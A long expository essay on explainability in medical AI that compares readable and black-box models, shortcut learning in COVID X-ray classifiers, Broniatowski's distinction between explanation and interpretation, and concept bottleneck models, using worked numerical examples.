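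In their reply, Hatherley and colleagues add that some clinicians want something other than maximum accuracy. Some pathologists said in interviews that they wanted a tool only to draw their attention to suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a blanket preference for accurate black boxes could itself be a lethal prejudice.

They show that this could happen, but they cite no trial in which patients did better with a readable but less accurate tool. They also point out that there was little evidence that even the most accurate medical AI benefited patients. London wants trials that compare a system with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. So both sides would judge a tool by results, and a trial of doctors using each tool would answer the question better than comparing the tools alone.

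A black box with an approximate explanation might offer some of both advantages. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, without a clinician, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

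### How a good score can mislead

The comparison with aspirin is imperfect because an aspirin tablet contains the same drug in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on local machines and habits. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays Classification* suggests how this could cause trouble. If a hospital keeps one X-ray machine on its Covid ward, and the machine leaves a recognisable trace in its images, a network can learn to detect the machine instead of the disease.

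Suppose two hospitals each X-ray 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have pneumonia. Hospital A uses its ward machine for 180 of the patients with pneumonia and 40 of the others. Hospital B uses the same type of machine for half of each group. One model predicts pneumonia whenever it detects that type of machine. Another looks for a sign of pneumonia in the lungs, and in both hospitals it correctly identifies 80% of the patients with pneumonia and 90% of those without it.

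| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia cases the machine-detecting model finds | 180 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Other patients it correctly clears | 760 of 800 | 400 of 800 |
| Its overall accuracy | 94% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the model that uses the lung sign | 88% | 88% |

A developer who tested only at Hospital A would choose the machine-detecting model, which does no better than chance at Hospital B. Testing on Hospital A patients who were kept out of training would not reveal this failure, because the same machine took their X-rays.

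Real networks have shown similar failures. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a different source. Models trained on data from a single region, which the researchers had expected to be safer, also did well on their own hospitals' images and badly on others. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap* reports that networks could still tell the data sources apart after the researchers removed several known cues, including large age differences, and cropped the images to the lungs.

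### What broader testing can and cannot do

People who judge systems by results answer that these models had not been tested enough. Breiman accepted that a model accurate in one context must be modified with data from a new context to stay accurate there. Developers should therefore test in many hospitals and keep checking after release. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, designed such a test with 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. Testing on later patients from the same place is easier but weaker. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis of COVID-19*, a study from Lombardy, used a test set separate in time but not in geography, and acknowledges that the model's performance on distant patients was unknown.

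Testing at more hospitals would reveal the problem with the machine-detecting model if the developer looked at each hospital's results separately, but an average could still hide it. If nine hospitals were like A and one were like B, the machine-detecting model would have an average accuracy of 89.6%, slightly higher than the 88% of the model that uses the lung sign.

Monitoring after release can catch changes that no earlier test included, such as a hospital moving its machines. But it needs reliable diagnoses to compare with the model's output, and if doctors are already following the model's advice, some patients will be harmed before anyone notices the errors. A hospital can reduce this risk by first running the model without showing doctors its output.

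Rare mistakes are difficult to rule out even with a large test. If a tool makes no dangerous mistakes in 1,000 randomly chosen cases, its true rate of such mistakes could still be about 0.3%, or 300 per 100,000 patients. A tool with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time ($0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$).

Some important outcomes never appear in the records, such as how asthmatic patients with pneumonia would fare at home. London would restrict each system to the exact task for which it has been validated, so a hospital could use the pneumonia models to predict deaths under usual care but not to decide whom to admit. This restriction is sensible, but monitoring cannot validate the models for admission decisions while hospitals keep admitting these asthmatic patients.

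The statistician David Cox raised the general problem in his comment on Breiman's article. People often need predictions for conditions very different from those in their data, such as how many cancers the United States would avoid if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Cox argued that such predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed, and thought it reasonable to build a model from whatever data exist, together with scientific common sense and subject knowledge, when data are too scarce for prediction but a decision has to be made.

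## The view that a system should convey its rationale, not its mechanism

A doctor who gets a total of 3 points from the hospital's tool can check the addition, as Rudin would want, or look up how often the tool's advice has turned out well, as London would want. She may still not know what 3 points mean for the patient in front of her. Broniatowski proposes that designers build systems that provide that meaning. A grey box in his sense would justify each output by its purpose and by what its users care about, without fully explaining its mechanism.

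### Explanation and interpretation

Computer scientists often treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms, but Broniatowski separates them. An explanation describes how a system produced an output, and is mainly useful to someone who wants to repair or improve the system. An interpretation gives the output a meaning in context, so that a person can decide what to do. When the engine warning light comes on in a car, "the computer detected an irregular fuel flow" is an explanation and "take the car to a mechanic" is an interpretation. (Rudin calls a model interpretable if people can follow its working, which is closer to what Broniatowski means by explainable.)

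His medical example is a system that uses logistic regression to advise doctors whether to prescribe antibiotics for coughs and sore throats. Antibiotics work against bacteria but not viruses. For one patient, the system puts the probability of a bacterial infection at 5% to 10% and recommends no antibiotics. An explanation would list the weight of each sign, such as fever, cough or swollen tonsils, and show how the weighted signs combine to give that probability. An interpretation would instead be that antibiotics have almost no chance of helping, could have unpleasant side effects, and, when used unnecessarily, could harm other people by making bacteria resistant.

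The model in this example is a white box, but a doctor could follow every step of the sum and still have to decide whether 10% is a lot. For this reason, Broniatowski doubts that simple models are interpretable in themselves. He similarly argues that the asthma term in the additive model for pneumonia can help a specialist find a fault but may not help a doctor choose a treatment.

The interpretation in this example describes the chance that antibiotics would help as "virtually nil", but out of 1,000 such patients, 50 to 100 would have a bacterial infection. Broniatowski says that an expert physician might prescribe antibiotics anyway, because it is better to be safe than sorry. So the same probability can support two simple messages that lead to opposite decisions. Whoever writes the interpretation has to decide whether 5% to 10% counts as "almost none" or "some". A doctor can make that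 judgement herself only if she sees the percentage.

### Fuzzy-trace theory

Broniatowski bases his distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed to explain how people remember information and use it to make decisions. According to the theory, people store both the exact words or numbers (the verbatim form) and the bottom-line meaning (the gist) at the same time. A patient who hears that there is a 7% chance of a bacterial infection may store both the figure and the thought "it's probably a virus". People do not derive the gist from the stored figure, so they can remember a number correctly and still have the wrong idea of what it means.

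People usually store several gists of the same information, some more precise than others, and prefer to decide with the simplest one that distinguishes their options. The simplest gists are categories, such as "some" and "none". If a doctor is choosing between two antibiotics and only one ever causes a rash, comparing "some risk" with "no risk" is enough. If both cause rashes, she needs to compare "more risk" with "less risk". If one drug causes more rashes but the other causes worse ones, she may need the actual numbers.

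The theory offers an explanation for an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain programme. The experimenters also describe the same programmes by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people will die for certain. Under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will. Given this description, most people choose the gamble, although they have no numerical reason to switch because each programme still saves 200 people on average.

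The gists do give a reason. In the first version, people compare "some are saved" with "perhaps some are saved, perhaps none", and since saving people is good, they choose the certain option. In the second version, they compare "some die" with "perhaps some die, perhaps none", and the gamble looks better. Researchers have tested this account by leaving out part of the gamble. When they mention only the one-third chance of saving 600 people, there is no "none" to compare with "some", and the preference for the certain option weakens. When they mention only the two-thirds chance of saving nobody, the preference returns. Broniatowski says the leading rival theory cannot account for key results like these, but he supports the gist theory, and much of the research comes from its supporters.

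If the theory is right, people who receive only exact numbers will supply the gist themselves, and may choose an unhelpful one. Broniatowski, Klein and Reyna (2014), in *Germs are germs, and why not take a risk?*, surveyed patients in an inner-city emergency department about antibiotics. They found that 76% endorsed the idea "why not take a risk", which was separate from any confusion between viruses and bacteria. A patient who compares "stay ill" with "perhaps get better" will want the drug even if the chance of getting better is tiny. A list of regression weights would not change that comparison, but a warning about side effects might, because it would show the patient that she could end up worse off.

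### Experts who decide well but cannot say how

Experts rely on gist more than novices do, at least in their own field. Broniatowski cites research in which expert tennis players tended to justify their actions by the goals of the game, while novices paid more attention to the mechanics of the stroke. Experts often cannot say exactly how they reach a decision, and in this they resemble a complex model that predicts well but that nobody can explain. But their clients do not have to trust them blindly. A patient can ask why her doctor recommends a treatment, and the doctor can answer in simple terms that relate the treatment to what the patient wants.

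Broniatowski proposes that engineers design machines to do the same. Like Broniatowski, Oh compares opaque models to human experts, but mainly to argue that a good record can justify trust. Broniatowski wants the machine to supply a rationale as well.

Broniatowski's argument depends on experts making good decisions even when their reasoning breaks formal rules. He cites Adam and Reyna's *Coherence and correspondence criteria for rationality* (2005), which assessed the coherence and accuracy of health professionals' estimates of the risks of sexually transmitted infections. The estimates broke rules of coherence, and their coherence was only weakly related to their accuracy. Broniatowski concludes from this work that a physician may choose the right treatment after a test even though she has miscalculated the probabilities.

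A calculation with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an infection, and a test correctly identifies 80 of them but gives a positive result for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. The probability that a patient with a positive result is infected is then 80 out of 170, or about 47%. A doctor who thinks it is 80% has made a serious mistake in arithmetic, but at either probability the patient may well be infected, and the doctor will rightly treat her or test her again.

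Now suppose only 10 of the 1,000 patients are infected. The same test will identify 8 of them and wrongly give a positive result for 99 healthy patients, so a patient who tests positive has about a 7% chance of being infected. A doctor who still thinks the chance is 80% will treat many healthy people. Her mistake was harmless in the first case only because it did not change the category.

Professionals' gists can be wrong too. *Fuzzy‐Trace Theory, Risk Communication, and Product Labeling in Sexually Transmitted Diseases* (Reyna and Adam, 2003), an earlier study of 174 people ranging from specialists to students, examined several biases in how health professionals estimate these risks. One was a tendency to overestimate how well condoms protect against common infections that do not fit people's idea of a typical one. A professional whose gist is "condoms prevent infection" will give poor advice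 about infections that spread through skin contact, which condoms prevent less reliably.

In *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, Reyna (2018) argues that certain biases grow as people gain experience, because experienced people rely more on gist, and that these departures from formal rationality are associated with healthier outcomes. This association does not show that the biases themselves improve outcomes, since experience could produce both.

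Other researchers worry more about incoherence. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* (2022) reports that 78.1% of the physicians in a survey rated a sequence of two steps as more likely to succeed than at least one of the steps alone, although a sequence can't be more likely to succeed than any of its steps. Many diagnoses involve more than one step, so such overestimates could affect patients, but doctors may not reason about real patients the way they answer a written survey.

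All these studies test coherence in Hammond's narrower sense. Their findings support Broniatowski's claim that experts can decide well without calculating correctly. But a physician can break a rule of probability and still give reasons other physicians would accept, so the findings do not show that experts decide well for reasons their colleagues would reject.

### Stating what each component is for

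Broniatowski turns the proposal into a design method by borrowing from the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who studied how technical experts think about complicated systems such as nuclear power plants. Rasmussen found that they describe the same system at several levels, from its physical parts up to its purpose. He called this an abstraction hierarchy. The table shows Broniatowski's example, a system that recommends whether to grant a loan, alongside the hospital tool.

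| Level | Loan system | Hospital tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Recommend whether to grant a loan | Advise whether a patient with suspected pneumonia needs a bed |
| Abstract function | Determine a credit score | Estimate how likely the patient is to deteriorate |
| General function | Deep neural network | X-ray network and points score |
| Physical function | Computation | Computation |
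| Physical form | Workstation and data storage | Hospital computers and X-ray archive |

An engineer looks at the level above to find out why something is there, and at the level below to find out how it works. The X-ray network is there because the hospital needs an estimate of the patient's risk, and it works by performing a very long series of computations. Explanations refer to the lower levels, while interpretations refer to the purpose at the top. Engineers often switch between levels when looking for a fault.

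Broniatowski points out that computing already depends on this arrangement. Programmers can ignore the physics of a computer chip as long as it stores and processes each bit correctly, but not if it overheats. The arrangement is riskier with a neural network, because chip makers design and test their products to behave as specified, while nobody designed the network's internal steps. A doctor can treat the output "fluid in the lung" as a fact about the patient only if the network is detecting fluid, and the output would read the same if the network had learned to recognise the ward's X-ray machine instead.

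The design method starts with "solution neutral" requirements, which specify what a component must achieve but not how to build it. Broniatowski's example is a classifier that must be at least 85% accurate, whichever algorithm the engineers choose. Requiring the model to be a rule list would not be solution neutral, so his approach conflicts with Rudin's wherever she would insist on a readable model. He also warns that standard measures such as accuracy may not match what the users need. Engineers would have to find out what the users are trying to achieve and choose measures to fit.

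The hospital might require the X-ray network to find, on each type of X-ray machine, at least 90% of the cases in which two radiologists agree that there is fluid. For the points score, it might require that no more than 1 in 200 patients whom the tool sends home come back needing oxygen within two days. These figures are also invented. Testing each component against its own requirement helps to locate a fault. If too many patients come back but the network meets its target, the doctors should probably look at the score.

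However, components that meet their separate requirements can still fail together. The network may miss 10% of the cases of fluid, and those may be mostly in older patients whose early symptoms add few points elsewhere in the score. The hospital therefore also has to test the whole tool against its purpose.

Writing down the system's purpose might have helped with the asthma problem, because anyone who compared that purpose with what the records measured could have seen the mismatch without reading the model's weights. But they would not have known which patients the mismatch affected, whereas the readable rule drew attention to asthma.

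### Reasons invented afterwards

The comparison with human experts assumes that their stated reasons at least partly reflect how they made their decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) gathered evidence that this is often untrue. In one experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it could have affected their choice when the researchers asked directly.

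Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation infer a plausible reason for their choice, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing what caused it. The reasons they give are accurate when the real cause is obvious and plausible, and wrong when it is not. This is a serious problem for copying the practice in machines, because the faults that most need finding are implausible ones, such as a pneumonia model relying on the type of X-ray machine.

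A designer could add a rationale to the hospital's tool without changing anything else, by having it display this message whenever the network reports fluid: "Fluid in the lung can make breathing worse quickly, so this patient is safer in hospital." The message fits the tool's purpose, and doctors would accept it, but it would be just as convincing if the network had detected the ward's machine instead of fluid. Language models make such rationales easy to produce, since they can write a fluent justification whether or not it reflects how they arrived at the answer. People may believe these justifications. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes how an articulate explanation from a skin-diagnosis tool can leave users convinced of a wrong answer.

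Information about the mechanism can reveal faults that a rationale would hide. Broniatowski describes a model that mistook a husky for a wolf. LIME, a tool that estimates which parts of an input affected a particular prediction, highlighted the snow in the background. A developer could use that information to start repairing the model. A message such as "wolves can be dangerous, so keep your distance" would have suited the system's purpose but would not have helped the developer find the fault.

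Broniatowski has a partial answer, because he treats rationales and explanations as separate requirements. Developers need to know the mechanism to find faults, while users and regulators mostly need to know what an output means for them. On this view, the doctor can rely on the message because someone else has checked the network.

He also ties the rationale to requirements that people can test. If the hospital has shown that the network detects fluid on every type of machine, the doctor has reason to believe the message without relying on the network's ability to describe itself. But then the testing justifies her trust, since the message explains what the output means without adding evidence that it is right. The limits of testing therefore apply here as well.

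The proposal does not include a test of whether a rationale is faithful, that is, whether the reasons it gives actually produced the output. Some users need faithful rationales. US lenders, for example, must name the real factors behind a refusal, and could not just say that the refusal helps to avoid bad loans. Broniatowski discusses a rejected tenant who learns that the problem is her lack of a rental history, and so knows what to fix. That explanation is useful only if the missing history led to the rejection. If the model rejected her because of her postcode, she could spend two years building up a history and be rejected again.

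### Where the gists would come from

Broniatowski suggests eliciting the simple messages from experts, though he acknowledges that the difficulty of doing this held back the early expert systems. He leaves open how much of the work a computer could do and how much experts would have to check.

More specific messages take more work to write. The hospital's score uses four yes-or-no findings, which have 16 possible combinations, so the doctors could write a message for each in an afternoon. With 20 findings, there would be more than a million combinations. The doctors could instead write a few general messages, such as "can safely go home" and "may deteriorate overnight", but many patients would then receive the same message, and a doctor would learn little about why it applied to her patient.

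Experts may also disagree about the gist. In 2002, US intelligence analysts disagreed about why Iraq wanted to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that the tubes were probably for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought this was possible but unlikely, and that the tubes were more likely for rockets. According to a 2004 report by the Senate's intelligence committee, analysts at another agency found the CIA's presentation "very compelling". The CIA's simpler message is now widely considered wrong. Fuzzy-trace theory may explain why it was persuasive, since people prefer a plain category to a comparison of likelihoods. The same preference would make it hard for people to give up a mistaken gist they got from a machine.

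Users who are good with numbers can more easily grasp what exact figures mean, and some users enjoy detailed reasoning while others avoid it. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability will suit everyone, and that designers should study each intended audience. A hospital might therefore need one set of messages for specialists and another for patients, each with its own tests.

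Broniatowski supports his distinction with some preliminary data from experiments with Gleaves and Schwartz, but a direct test of the proposal would have to examine whether a gist improves decisions. Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues plan such a test in *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*. Medical students and doctors would read about a model that advises on antibiotics, either a logistic regression or a decision tree. Some would get a literal description of the model, others its gist in computer science terms, and others its gist in clinical terms. A control group would see no model. Everyone would then decide whether to prescribe antibiotics for eight hypothetical patients.

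The eight patients cover every combination of whether official guidelines, an experienced physician's gist and the model each favour withholding antibiotics. The researchers could therefore tell which of the three someone was following. They expect experienced doctors to rely on gist and be less influenced by the model, and people with a weaker grasp of the gist to defer to the model even when it is wrong.

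Broniatowski and colleagues also plan to ask participants how well they understood the model, but note that such answers cannot reveal a misunderstanding. Someone with the wrong gist may feel that everything is clear. They would also measure which gists people endorse and how often people's decisions agree with the model's. Agreement alone is weak evidence of success, because a persuasive message could increase it whether the model's advice is good or bad. The most informative cases will therefore be the patients for whom the model is wrong. The researchers had not yet piloted the study when they presented the plan.

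## Combining in sequence: a learned part finds the concepts and a readable part decides

In the hospital's tool, the network supplies a finding, and the doctors' score then uses it to give advice. People with different views on readability have reasons to like this arrangement. It uses the black box only for work that nobody knows how to write rules for, such as interpreting an image, and leaves the decision to a component people can follow. Testers can measure how often the network gets each finding right, as well as how good the final advice is. A doctor who notices that a finding is wrong can correct it and recalculate the score.

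### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave this design its usual name and compared several ways of building it. A network $g$ turns the input $x$, such as an X-ray, into values for $k$ named concepts. A predictor $f$ then turns those values into the output:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

The concepts are a bottleneck because $f$ receives nothing else. Researchers had built such models for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate, and people concluded that using named concepts reduces accuracy. Koh and colleagues showed that an ordinary network is simple to convert by resizing one layer to have one value per concept and training those values to match human labels.

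Training therefore requires examples with labels for the concepts as well as for the outcome. In independent training, developers train $g$ to predict the concepts and separately train $f$ on the concept labels that people supplied. In sequential training, they train $g$ first and then train $f$ on what $g$ actually outputs, mistakes included. In joint training, they adjust both at once to minimise

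$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big) + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the label for concept $j$ in example $i$. $L_Y$ is the penalty for a wrong output, $L_{C_j}$ is the penalty for a wrong concept, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. A very large $\lambda$ gives much the same result as sequential training. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the model is an ordinary network, and its "concepts" need not match their names.

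The choice matters when the network makes systematic mistakes. Suppose the hospital's X-ray network often mistakes old scars for fluid. Independent training would weight fluid as if a radiologist had confirmed it. Sequential training would give it less weight, because the network identifies fluid less reliably than a radiologist does. Joint training could also change the network's outputs, so that "fluid" came to mean anything that helps predict whether a patient will deteriorate. The hospital's doctors wrote their score without looking at the network's outputs, so their tool is closest to the independent version.

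### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the designs on two data sets. One has 36,369 knee X-rays, which the models graded for arthritis on a four-level scale. Its ten concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Bird species wrong |
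|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce performance, and the sequential version matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The knee task suits the design unusually well because radiologists use the same ten concepts when they assign the grade.

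Koh and colleagues sketch why a bottleneck can need less data. They consider a simplified case in which the concepts depend linearly on the input and the outcome depends linearly on the concepts. With many training examples, the bottleneck's excess error (its error beyond what noise makes unavoidable), divided by that of an ordinary linear model, is at most

$$\frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

Here $d$ is the number of input values, and $r$ is the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the outcome. With 1,000 input values, 10 concepts and an outcome ten times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the outcome, it is about 0.5. So a short list of concepts that people can label reliably helps most. This assumes that the list leaves out nothing important.

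The bottleneck also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. The researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of the test pictures, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share a concept such as a black wing, and the training pictures therefore showed black wings against many backgrounds, so the background was a poor clue to the concept. The bottleneck would not give this protection in a hospital where almost every patient with fluid has an X-ray from the same ward machine, because the machine would then be a clue to the concept.

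Only some of these models have a readable second step. For the birds, $f$ was a single layer of weights, so a person could follow the sum for any one species, although there are 22,400 weights in all. For the knees, $f$ was a small neural network. When the researchers replaced it with a linear model, accuracy hardly changed at first, but correcting the concepts helped less, for reasons they could not explain.

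### Correcting a concept

Suppose the hospital's network reports fluid for a 70-year-old patient with normal blood oxygen and no history of asthma. She scores 2 for the fluid and 1 for her age, so the tool recommends admission. Her doctor looks at the X-ray, recognises an old scar and changes the finding to "no fluid". The total falls to 1, and the tool recommends sending her home.

A doctor can also change a finding to see what the tool would have advised, but this does not show what would happen if the patient's condition changed in that way. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee, which may be a good sign of arthritis without causing it. Changing "swollen" to "not swollen" could change the predicted grade, but reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

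Koh and colleagues measured the benefit of corrections by replacing the network's concept values with the labels in the data set. Correcting two concepts per knee reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, accuracy didn't rise much until the researchers had corrected several concepts, partly because they chose the concepts at random.

Independently trained models responded best to corrections. On the knee data, the independent model performed slightly worse than the other two bottlenecks before any correction but better than both after all ten concepts were corrected, because its $f$ had learned from true concept values. In a joint model that gave the concepts very little weight, corrections slightly increased the error. A developer who compares models only on their uncorrected accuracy could therefore choose one that gets worse when a doctor corrects its concepts.

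Newer models show similar gains. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that strengthening the concepts labelled as present raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and from 76.5% to 83.2% on the birds. On the birds, the change corrected about 61% of the wrong answers but made about 10% of the right answers wrong. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that the wrong concepts were strengthened, accuracy on the birds fell to 53.5%, which shows that the gain depended on what the concepts meant.

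These experiments overstate how well the method would work in practice, because data-set labels stand in for a person who never makes a mistake. Koh and colleagues also gave every bird of a species the same concept values, so a correction could reveal something about the species that the photograph did not show. They limited this problem by correcting only visible concepts, but still called the results optimistic. The test in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) is even more favourable to the method. Its model classifies a picture from a written caption, which serves as the bottleneck. The researchers added to each caption the concept ranked highest for the correct class, which a user could pick only by already knowing that class. Accuracy on the 20 most misclassified classes rose by 12 to 14 points.

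A doctor has time to check only a few findings, so it matters which ones the tool selects for her. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a second model to pick the concepts most likely to affect each prediction. On the birds with shuffled backgrounds, 7 corrections chosen this way gave the same accuracy as 30 corrections with a linear model.

Correcting only some of the concepts can make the results worse. *TRACE* (2026) describes a bottleneck for judging from brain scans how a tumour has responded to treatment. A fixed clinical rule turns measurements into percentage changes, and the changes into a category. When researchers corrected concepts in order of importance, the results improved quickly over about the first five. When they corrected more than two in random order, the results were worse than with no corrections, because a corrected measurement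 could contradict an uncorrected percentage. The hospital would have the same problem if a doctor corrected a blood oxygen reading and the tool didn't update the finding "low blood oxygen". A designer can avoid this by letting people edit only the original measurements and recalculating everything that depends on them.

Real users correct much less than the simulations assume. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to tell two kinds of sparrow apart, or to spot fraudulent emails, with help from a model that used six concepts. About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. On the birds, participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. On the emails, they changed 22% and 9%, perhaps because it is harder to say whether an email conveys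 "time pressure" than whether a bird has a striped chest. Participants classified 88% of the birds correctly when they had edited a concept and 79% when they had not, but editing made no significant difference on the emails.

### Recognising buildings by their parts

*Greybox XAI* uses a similar sequence, but its network also locates each concept in the image. For photographs of historic buildings, the network assigns every pixel either to a type of part, such as a horseshoe arch, or to the background. A simple step then discards the positions and records each type of part as present (1) or absent (0). For each architectural style, logistic regression adds up the weights of the parts that are present, and it chooses the style with the highest total. The researchers trained the network and the regression separately.

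They tested the system on about 1,500 photographs of façades in four styles, with labels for 15 types of part. It identified the style correctly in 94.0% of cases, while three strong opaque networks scored between 95.7% and 96.5%. On a second data set of everyday objects, with more classes and more parts, it scored 88.3%, while the opaque networks scored between 90.1% and 90.9%. When the regression used the correct parts from the human labels, it got 97.7% of the buildings right, more than any of the opaque networks. Much of the system's error on buildings therefore seems to come from the network missing parts or detecting ones that aren't there.

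Art historians had drawn up a chart of which parts belong to which style, and a classifier that applied the chart without any training was right only 54.8% of the time. Real buildings often lack some of the typical parts, and rebuilding over the centuries has mixed the styles. Yet the pairs of parts and styles with positive weights in the regression matched the experts' chart exactly. The chart had the right parts for each style but lacked weights for how much each part should count, which the regression learned from the data. This is a reason to be cautious about human-authored components that only list what goes with what. It applies less to the hospital's score, since the doctors chose points as well as findings.

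When the network marks parts that aren't there, the regression can produce the wrong style and list those same parts as the reason. A user who knows what a horseshoe arch looks like can catch this by looking at the marked photograph. The system doesn't explain why it assigns a pixel to a particular part.

### How detection errors add up

The hospital might extend its tool so that networks detect five findings from scans and notes. If each finding is correct for 95% of patients and the errors are independent, all five will be correct for only

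$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

or 77% of patients. In practice the errors may not be independent. A blurred scan could cause several mistakes at once, which would leave more patients with no mistakes at all. Depending on how the errors coincide, the share of patients with five correct findings could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

Whether an incorrect finding changes the advice depends on the decision rule. The table compares a rule that admits a patient only if she has all five findings with one that requires at least three. For each rule, it gives the chance that errors in the findings change the tool's advice, assuming the errors are independent.

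| Findings the patient really has | Rule requires all five | Rule requires at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 12.9% |

The rule that requires all five findings fails for nearly a quarter of the patients who have them, because one missed finding sends a patient home. The rule that requires three almost never fails for a patient with all five, because the networks would have to miss at least three. Its mistakes are concentrated among patients near the threshold, so a hospital with many such patients would gain less from it.

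Weights have a similar effect. In the doctors' existing score, a patient with fluid in the lung and low blood oxygen has at least 4 points, so no mistake about her age or asthma could take her below the threshold of 3. Missing the fluid could, because she would lose 2 points. The hospital should therefore put most of its testing effort into the findings worth the most points.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses Sudoku to study the strict kind of rule. A completed board is valid only if all nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contain every digit once, so a model that checks boards has 27 concepts. If it misjudges each one independently with probability $\epsilon$, it will reject a valid board with probability $1-(1-\epsilon)^{27}$. That is about 75% when $\epsilon$ is 5%, and still about 24% when $\epsilon$ is 1%. Long lists of conditions that must all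 hold are common in law and safety engineering, and a learned detector has to be extremely accurate to be useful for them. One remedy is to have a person check the uncertain cases. In the Sudoku example, the model selects the two most informative rows, columns or blocks for someone to check.

### What an incomplete list leaves out

Even perfect detection cannot make up for a missing concept. If two patients have the same values for every concept, $f$ gives the same output for both, even if their X-rays differ in other ways.

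Suppose 100 patients have fluid in the lung and no other finding. In 80 of them the fluid is in one lung, and 8 of these will deteriorate. In the other 20 it is in both lungs, and 16 will deteriorate. A tool whose only relevant concept is "fluid in the lung" has to give the same advice for all 100. If it advises sending them home, it makes 24 mistakes. With the extra concept "fluid in both lungs", it could advise admitting the 20 and sending the 80 home, making 12 mistakes (4 unnecessary admissions and 8 patients wrongly sent home). An ordinary network could learn this distinction from the X-rays without anyone naming it.

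*Greybox XAI* has a gap of this kind. In the experts' chart, rounded arches, portholes and doorways with a lintel belong to both Baroque and Renaissance buildings. If the network finds only these three, their weights add up to 0.30 for Baroque and 0.06 for Renaissance, so Baroque will always score higher than Renaissance. The list also leaves out the number, size and position of the parts, any of which might help to separate the styles.

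Developers can add a side channel that carries some information directly from the input to the output, bypassing the concepts, as Guide Labs does in its language model Steerling-8B. This can recover accuracy, but Koh and colleagues point out that it makes corrections less effective. If a doctor changes "fluid" to "no fluid", the side channel may still carry signs of fluid to the output. The side channel also means that people can't tell from the concepts alone why the tool gave its advice.

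The other remedy is a longer list, and its main drawback is the extra labelling. Skirzyński and colleagues note that a task with 20 concepts needs 20 extra labels for every example. Few data sets have such labels, and 72 of the 123 papers on concept bottlenecks they surveyed used the same collection of bird photographs. Many published results on the method may therefore reflect that one unusual collection.

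### Using a language model to find the concepts

Language models offer a cheaper way to get concepts, at least from text. *ClinStructor* (2025) describes an early example, the Text Bottleneck Model. A language model reads a set of restaurant reviews and suggests concepts such as "service" and "food quality", and the system trains a small readable model to predict the rating from them. The language model then extracts more concepts from the reviews with the largest errors, and the process repeats. This fills gaps in the list systematically, but it is slow and expensive, and *ClinStructor* notes that its developers tested it only on simple tasks with about 250 examples. *ClinStructor* itself extracts all the features from clinical text in a single step.

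A few concepts can be enough to classify some texts. The email model that Bogani and colleagues built uses six, including "time pressure", "attachment interaction" and "reply request". A neural network with fixed values converts each email into numbers, six simple classifiers detect the concepts, and logistic regression decides whether the email is fraudulent. The researchers trained the regression on 551 emails, and the whole model classified 92.3% of the test emails correctly. They took the concepts from a data set that already had labels, so the result doesn't show that a language model would have found the same six.

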